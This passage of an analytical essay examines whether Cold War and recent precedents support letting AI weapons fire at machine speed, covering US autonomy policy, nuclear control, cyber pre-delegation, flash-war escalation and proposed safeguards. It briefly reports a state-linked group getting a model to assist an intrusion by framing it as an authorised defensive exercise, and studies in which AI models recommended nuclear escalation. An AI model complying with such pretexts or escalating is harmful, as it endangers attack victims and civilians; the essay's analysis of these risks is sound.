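NSPM-11 requires the new directive to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", and the Pentagon must review it every year. The memorandum does not mention the phrase about human judgement, so the Pentagon could keep, clarify or drop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urges the department to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

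The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the phrase and the review into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would also add some requirements that the phrase leaves out. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

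The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be its most useful provision, although calculating how often automatic modes go wrong would also require figures on how often crews use them. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but this year's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

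The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*). By early December, there was no public sign that the Senate committee's rules had become law.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The same draft would forbid using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Several governments have already promised something similar. In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or set up any way to verify it.

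A promise of human control is also much weaker than a promise that a president will decide. The advance permission American generals held in 1960 would satisfy the 2024 statement, because a human would still decide. So would the Soviet Perimeter system, in which, by most accounts, a junior officer in a bunker would have made the final choice.

American policy had been more exact. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because it covers the warning a president receives. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and the president had ten minutes to respond, a rule that covered only the decision would be met as long as the president made it, even though the president would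 know only what the machine had reported.

In October 2024 the administration repeated this commitment in rules that accompanied its national security memorandum on AI. Those rules have probably lapsed, because NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance". A statute from December 2024 remains. Congress declared in it that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

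The Senate committee's ban would be firmer, but it covers only the decision to launch or detonate. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June.

Late in 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control. It called for human control over such systems, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

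### Cyber operations

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber weapons. Governments have taken pre-delegation further with these weapons than with any others outside air defence. Feaver and Geers studied the nuclear precedent largely to see what it implied for cyber conflict.

Feaver and Geers find that speed favours pre-delegation, because malicious software can spread through a network before an operator has finished describing the problem to a superior. Doubt about who is behind an attack is a reason not to pre-delegate, because an attacker can work through somebody else's computers and a fast counterattack may hit a bystander. They therefore think pre-delegation suits defence better than attack, much as they found it easier to justify for nuclear anti-aircraft missiles than for bombers.

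Suppose a cyberattack on a naval base comes from a server in a foreign hospital. The base can block the server at once without knowing who controls it, and can restore the connection later if the block was a mistake. Disabling the server might also stop the attack, but it could shut down the hospital, and whoever hijacked the server could switch to another.

American rules have nonetheless moved toward faster approval of offensive cyber operations. Under a directive that Barack Obama signed in 2012, any operation likely to have significant consequences needed the president's specific approval. In August 2018 Donald Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The text is classified, but in 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations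 in cyberspace.

Congress added its own standing permission the same month. If the president and the defence secretary find that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the United States, they may authorise Cyber Command to take proportional action in foreign networks to disrupt it. Because the finding concerns a whole campaign, officials have time to work out who is responsible before anyone acts. This handles attribution fairly well for operations that take weeks to plan, but helps little against an attack that will be over in a minute.

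These permissions go to people. It is not publicly known whether American software may strike back by itself. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would detect foreign cyberattacks and could retaliate without human involvement. He objected that an attacker in one country could make an attack appear to come from another, and the program would then hit the wrong country. The agency has not confirmed his account.

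## Does this record support letting AI systems fire at machine speed?

Machine-speed war is fighting in which detection, decision and firing follow each other faster than a person can review them. Ships and missile batteries have fought that way for a few seconds at a time since the Cold War, and AI could extend it to many more weapons and targets. Some writers think the older practice already provides the rules for that expansion, while others see it as a warning. The old cases may also be too different to help either side much.

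### Three readings of the same history

*Machines Under Command*, an essay in The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, argues that the US military solved the problem decades ago with its weapons control statuses. A soldier on weapons free does not ask before every shot, because the commander made the important judgement when setting the status. The essay proposes that commanders set a status for each AI weapon according to how hard it is to tell targets from everything else. In a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, where the essay expects few civilian ships, an AI weapon might operate on free or tight. In central Tehran it would be on hold, and a person would authorise each shot. In both places, the commander who set the status would be responsible for the result.

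This deals well with the complaint that nobody would be responsible for what a machine does. It also recognises that waiting can be deadly, as it was for 37 sailors on *Stark*. But a crew on weapons free can still decline to fire, which a machine in automatic mode will not do. Weapons tight also depends on correct identification. If the same AI identifies the ship and fires at it, weapons tight won't stop it from firing at a ship it has wrongly identified as hostile. *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* both fired at the wrong aircraft at sea, which the essay treats as the easy environment.

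Scharre takes the same history as a warning, because the Patriot operators of 2003 were nominally in control but trusted the machine too much to exercise that control. He measures the danger by "damage potential", the harm a system could do after it starts to go wrong and before somebody stops it. If a faulty weapon fires at a new target every ten seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to notice the fault and switch it off, it will fire at six wrong targets. Twenty weapons running the same software in the same conditions would share the fault and fire at 120, whereas human crews seldom all make the same mistake at once.

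In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer draw partly on the Cold War and expect autonomous weapons to cause an arms race and make crises less stable. Scharre, however, sees clear value in defences with a supervised automatic mode, which at least 30 countries have, because a large salvo could overwhelm any operator. These defences protect places with people in them, fire at objects and vehicles, and have a crew close enough to physically disable them.

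The closest published argument to the third reading is in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article about AI and nuclear weapons. It finds logical arguments both for and against the claim that AI will make nuclear war more likely, but no evidence yet that could settle the matter. It predicts that people will trust a new technology too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and about the right amount once they have experience with it. It gives the Patriot shootdowns as one example of too much trust. If that is right, it is hard to predict how crews will handle a mature AI system from an accident in 2003, or how they will handle a new one from Phalanx's good safety record.

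Each reading is right about some weapons. What matters is how closely a particular AI weapon resembles the ones that produced the record.

### Rules that nobody can read

An officer can read an Aegis doctrine statement and see that an airliner at 10,000 metres will fail the height test. A learned model's criteria come from training examples, and nobody can check them line by line. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. That figure measures how well the image fits what the model learned. It may be a good guide to whether a truck is there in clear weather and familiar terrain, but it is worthless if the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool the model.

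Some AI systems, unlike doctrine statements, can also be prompted to exceed their limits. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group got a model to do most of the work of an intrusion against about 30 organisations by telling it that the operation was an authorised defensive exercise.

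Fixed rules are easier to correct than a learned model, though not necessarily more accurate. Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to include the Tornado, and a model trained on real flight data might have told the two apart. But the British inquiry could find that description and say how to narrow it. A similar fault in a learned model would be harder to find, and harder to correct without affecting something else the model does.

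The larger difficulty is that a learned model needs its own track record. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights in 2003, or about one in 20,000. A common rule of thumb is that after a run of trials without an error, the true error rate is probably below three divided by the number of trials. By that rule, a new model would have to handle 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake before anyone could be fairly confident that it was at least as reliable as Patriot. Strictly, the count starts again whenever engineers retrain the model. Simulation can easily supply that many trials, but only for problems that somebody thought to simulate, which probably would not have included the radar interference that created a false missile over Iraq.

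### Targets on the ground

A missile heading for a ship has no crew and no civilian use, and it cannot surrender. A computer can recognise it fairly well by its speed and course. On land, the same kind of object may be a lawful target in one place and civilian property in another.

Scharre describes an American crew in the 1999 Kosovo war who were guiding a bomb by camera toward a reported Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The coordinates had come through the normal targeting system, so a weapon guided only by them would have hit the church.

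People are harder still to classify, because what makes someone a lawful target is often what they are doing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A commander can't learn from the history of Aegis or Patriot what score would be high enough to justify firing, since neither system ever had to classify people this way.

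AI weapons have reportedly killed civilians in open territory at least once. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), on 6 July 2026 Russia sent a group of drones, which their operators could no longer control, to Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. The drones were searching for fuel canisters, which they had been trained to recognise. One miscalculated its flight path and exploded, killing three people who were running for shelter nearby. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime.

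The immediate error was in navigation, and a weapon with fixed rules could also make it. Somebody made a worse error by choosing as the target a class of object that stands beside ordinary petrol stations, and sending the drones where nobody could call them back. CAPTOR's designers had at least chosen a target with almost no civilian equivalent.

Distance makes all of this harder. A weapon that reaches ten times as far as Phalanx covers a hundred times the area, and its crew must know about everyone in that area. The weapon may also lose contact with its crew, and Scharre sorts weapons by what they do when that happens. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one keeps looking for new targets on its own. Lost contact is the central problem for a drone 200 km behind enemy lines, but it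 hardly arises for the defences of ships and bases, because a short cable connects them to their crews.

### Stopping a missile and answering one

An interceptor has to be launched before the incoming missile arrives, but a counterattack does not have that deadline, because it cannot stop a missile that is already in the air. It may still be urgent, since the enemy's launcher may fire again or drive away, and one's own weapons may not survive the next salvo. But there are usually minutes to decide, and a mistaken counterattack does much more harm than a mistaken interception.

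On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. An autonomous system in his place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do, as Scharre says. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* concludes that it would have fired, which goes too far, because a rule that waited for an actual explosion, as Perimeter reportedly did, would have prevented that. Having Petrov there helped because he could doubt the warning even though nobody had foreseen the problem with sunlight on clouds or written a rule for an attack of only five missiles.

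### The flash-war argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if both sides hand retaliation to machines, a false alarm could become a full-scale war before anyone steps in. CNAS (2018), the think tank where Scharre works, called this a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

That afternoon an automated program sold a very large block of stock futures in 20 minutes, a sale that would normally have taken hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the falling price and to each other, and the Dow Jones index lost about 9 per cent in roughly five minutes. The exact cause is still disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and an official said that his conduct had contributed to the crash. Most analyses agree that the programs at least made it worse. The programs could do this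 without malfunctioning, because each was following its own sensible rule.

A simple model shows when weapons could do the same. Suppose each side's system answers every shot with two of its own, and each exchange takes five seconds. One stray shot leads to two, then four, then eight. After a minute, or twelve exchanges, the latest salvo would be 4,096 shots if ammunition didn't run out first. If each system instead fires one shot for every two it sees, the firing soon dies out. Escalation therefore depends on how strongly each side replies and how long each exchange takes.

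A flash war, in which automated systems escalate against each other before people can intervene, is most plausible where replies are nearly instant, as in cyber operations or between drones at close range, and where each side's machines may attack as well as defend. Automatic interception carries less of this risk, because a gun that destroys a missile beside its own ship gives the enemy's system nothing to respond to. Distance also lowers the risk. If every reply is a missile with a ten-minute flight, twelve replies in a row take two hours, which gives ministers time to telephone each other.

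There is little evidence that letting AI systems fire at machine speed would cause unintended escalation. In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, which is worrying because the level of autonomy is a safety setting. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. But this was only one game, and RAND called the report exploratory.

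In this record, real weapons systems set each other off in two small incidents, both among allies. In 2003 a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar. In 1991 *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun fired at decoy chaff launched by *Missouri*. Each incident ended after one exchange, partly because nothing on the other side was set to fire back automatically.

The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes how fighting escalated in a single day in February 2018 after an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syria's air defences. The exchange continued until Russia intervened. This looks much like the escalation the flash-war argument predicts, but it happened at human speed. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone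 in 2019, Donald Trump ordered a strike, then reconsidered and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, which an automatic system would not have done.

The same article also reports contrary evidence from the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who found in wargames and surveys that officers retaliate less harshly for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. Replacing people with machines at the front could therefore make each side's response less harsh, provided that a person still decides how to respond.

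Experiments with AI models are hard to apply to weapons, partly because a language model advising a president is very different from a system that aims a gun. The results also depend heavily on the instructions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports studies in which AI systems recommended more aggressive moves than human strategists did, including nuclear escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) runs leading models through simulated nuclear crises. In one scenario, the model is told that defeat means the end of its country's independence and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this may only be following its instructions.

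In the spring of 2026, American forces in the Middle East reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war" (Ruberry 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). Only one side was using the AI, and people were preparing to act on its answer. For now, that seems a likelier danger than a flash war, in which opposing automatic weapons drive each other to escalate. No such case is publicly known, and Scharre still posed flash war as a question in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

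Fear of such a war could do harm even if the war never happens. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that a government afraid of losing a conventional war very quickly might decide to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or go back to pre-delegating their use. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) raises a similar worry, but adds that autonomous systems might give leaders more time.

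### A circuit breaker for war

Stock exchanges responded to the 2010 crash with circuit breakers for individual shares, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. On one day in August 2015, these breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that war has no referee to call a "time out".

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty in which states would agree on how to measure escalation, using factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If this measure rose too fast, every AI weapon would pause or scale back its attacks while surveillance continued. The paper acknowledges that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold and that a defender might lose ground during a pause.

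A more basic problem is that the number of fronts changes over days, while a flash war would happen in seconds, so the measure would register the danger too late. Each side would also have to trust that the other's weapons had paused. A limit that a country sets on its own weapons is more practical. If a system must stop after five shots until a person renews its permission, the doubling in the example ends at the third exchange, whatever the enemy does.

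### Would the proposed safeguards have worked?

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", a document that a commander would sign before an autonomous weapon goes into action. It would cover the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions it may operate in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. Before signing, the commander would work through the weapon's decisions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would slow down a fast system until they could follow each choice, and speed up a slow one.

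The idea comes from medicine, where patients write advance directives for a time when they can no longer decide. Devitt concedes that these directives have a poor record, since illness near the end of life seldom goes as patients planned. The hope is that a machine is easier to plan for, because its makers can restrict what it does.

Such a rehearsal might have saved Lieutenant White, because a slowed-down simulation would have shown that the order to ready the launchers also fired them. But the units had improvised that arrangement during the war. A directive helps only if such a change cancels it and requires everyone to rehearse again in the simulator, and a unit under attack would be tempted to skip that.

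In the Tornado case, people failed to act on test results they already had. On *Gettysburg*, a directive could have made working IFF a condition of firing, but the sailors on duty did not know that theirs had failed. The weapon would have had to test its own equipment and require approval to fire if the test failed. Iran's units might have spared Oman if their instructions had clearly listed the countries they must not hit, as a directive is meant to do. A directive would apply only for a specified period, but Devitt's list of its contents has no separate entry for what ends the authority, which was what mattered after Iran's ceasefire.

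A minimum decision time is a simpler rule. *Scientific American* cites a century of psychology to argue that people who decide in less than a minute overlook contradictory evidence and suppress their doubts. But Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds on *Vincennes*, and in that time the crew became more certain of a mistake. A one-minute minimum would also rule out firing at a missile that arrives 31 seconds after it crosses the horizon. The rule suits decisions that can wait, such as the one on B-59. By both of the main accounts, the captain gave up the idea of using his nuclear torpedo once other officers had a chance to speak to him.

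Oktenli proposes a shorter pause, in which the system would wait a fixed time before an action with grave consequences and abort if no authorisation came. The check would sit outside the AI, preferably in hardware, so that nobody could persuade the model to skip it. It would have stopped the launch that killed White and saved Flight PS752, whose attacker fired after his request for approval went unanswered. It would not have protected the Tornado, the Iran Air flight or the jets returning to the *Truman*, because someone with authority approved each shot.

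Oktenli would require human approval for actions that risk irreversible harm, but when a missile is approaching a ship, doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. *Stark*'s crew, for example, did not fire at the missiles that hit the ship.

The last design is permission that expires unless a person renews it. Directive 3000.09 already requires limits of time and area, and a country could add a limit on the number of shots. *Jarrett*'s gun was still in automatic mode hours after the morning's attack, so a two-hour limit would have made somebody reconsider, though with a fresh missile warning the crew might well have renewed the permission. If Iran's provincial units had needed new permission every day, their fire would have stopped within a day of the ceasefire. But a unit that lost contact during the war would also have had to stop firing, and Iran had delegated the authority to prevent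 that.

A limit on shots could ease this conflict, for example by letting a unit that is cut off fire up to 20 more missiles. The limit would guard against the failure that Scharre fears most, a weapon that keeps repeating its mistake. It would not have prevented most of the friendly fire in this history, which took only one or two missiles each time.

### Two invented cases

This section applies the five questions from the beginning to two hypothetical AI weapons. One defends an air base against small drones, and the other strikes missile launch sites after an attack. The answers below are about as cautious as they can be without making either weapon useless.

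| | Air base under drone attack | Launch sites after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the authority? | The officer in charge of the base's air defence, who may not pass it on | A senior regional commander, under written instructions from the government |
| What triggers it? | Ten or more drones within 5 km, on both radar and camera | Confirmed explosions at home, and a launch traced to a particular site |
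| What does it cover? | Small uncrewed aircraft within 3 km and outside the landing path, for 10 minutes and 60 shots | Launchers in one named region, for two hours and five strikes |
| What enables or blocks it? | A key beside the gun | A code that the government releases |
| What ends it? | The clock, the shot limit, the key, or a fault in the equipment that recognises friends | The clock, the strike limit, an order, or loss of contact |

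An operator defending an air base has time to approve a shot at a single slow drone. If 40 arrive together and cover the last 3 km in 60 seconds, the operator has 1.5 seconds for each. The case for automatic fire therefore depends on the number of drones, and permission to use it should depend on that number too.

The precedents are useful for designing the AI gun. Phalanx shows that a short range limits the area enough for a crew to know who is nearby. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases, automatically creates a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, and an operator confirms each target before the system fires. The AI gun could use the same zone and drop the confirmation only during a mass attack. The *Stark* case is a reason for the system to sound an alarm when drones appear, because a crew that has not noticed them will not use the key. The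 *Gettysburg* case is the reason for the last entry in the table.

A mistake would also do less harm than it did with Patriot, because if the gun fires only at small drones, most false alarms will destroy an unmanned machine. No precedent can show how often this particular model would mistake a light aircraft for a drone, or where its missed rounds would fall, which matters if there is a town beyond the fence. The base would need to run trials in its own surroundings. After each retraining, the crew should go back to approving every shot until the new version has passed those trials. Under these conditions, the record supports letting the gun fire by itself.

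The old cases mostly give reasons to doubt that AI systems should be allowed to fire at launch sites at machine speed. In 2003, Patriot's computers tracked a missile that did not exist and showed a launch point for it in Iraq. A weapon with permission to strike back at launch points would have had a target. Requiring a confirmed explosion first removes that danger without weakening the defence against the first missile, which no counterattack could have stopped. But the explosion could still be an accident or an attack by somebody else. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, imagines leaders in a Pacific crisis receiving computer-generated options with confidence scores while it is still uncertain who is responsible for what.

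The next difficulty is authority, because a long-standing principle of just war holds that the decision to go to war belongs to a political community. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, doubts that a machine that starts hostilities with no human involved can satisfy this principle. A government could reply that it made the decision in advance, as Eisenhower did. But Eisenhower's commanders still had to judge whether events matched his instructions, and he worried that even a general might treat two torpedoes as a major attack. The objection is much weaker if a government has already decided to go to war and the war has begun, and hitting launchers is then closer to an ordinary military operation.

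The territory covered could also be wider than it looks. Some countries run their nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, so a strike on an apparently ordinary launcher might look to its owner like the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. If that owner also has an automatic system, the doubling in the flash-war example can begin. Five strikes may be enough to start a war, even though a limit of five would keep one side's part in the doubling small.

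Firing at machine speed would help less than one might expect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that a mobile launcher can move while the information travels and the weapon flies. If the flight takes ten minutes, a commander who spends two minutes checking the target adds a fifth to the delay. Those two minutes will sometimes let a launcher escape and fire again, and missile defences may not stop what it fires. The machine could still search for the launcher and prepare the strike, and if the weapon can turn back, it could set off while the commander decides.

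The permission in the table lapses when contact is lost, the opposite of what Eisenhower and Iran arranged. That makes it useless to a government that mainly fears being killed in the first attack. To address that fear, the government would have to let the weapon keep searching for targets with nobody left to stop it or signal that the war was over. No automatic defence in service offers a precedent. Perimeter comes closest, but even its designers seem to have left the final decision to a person.
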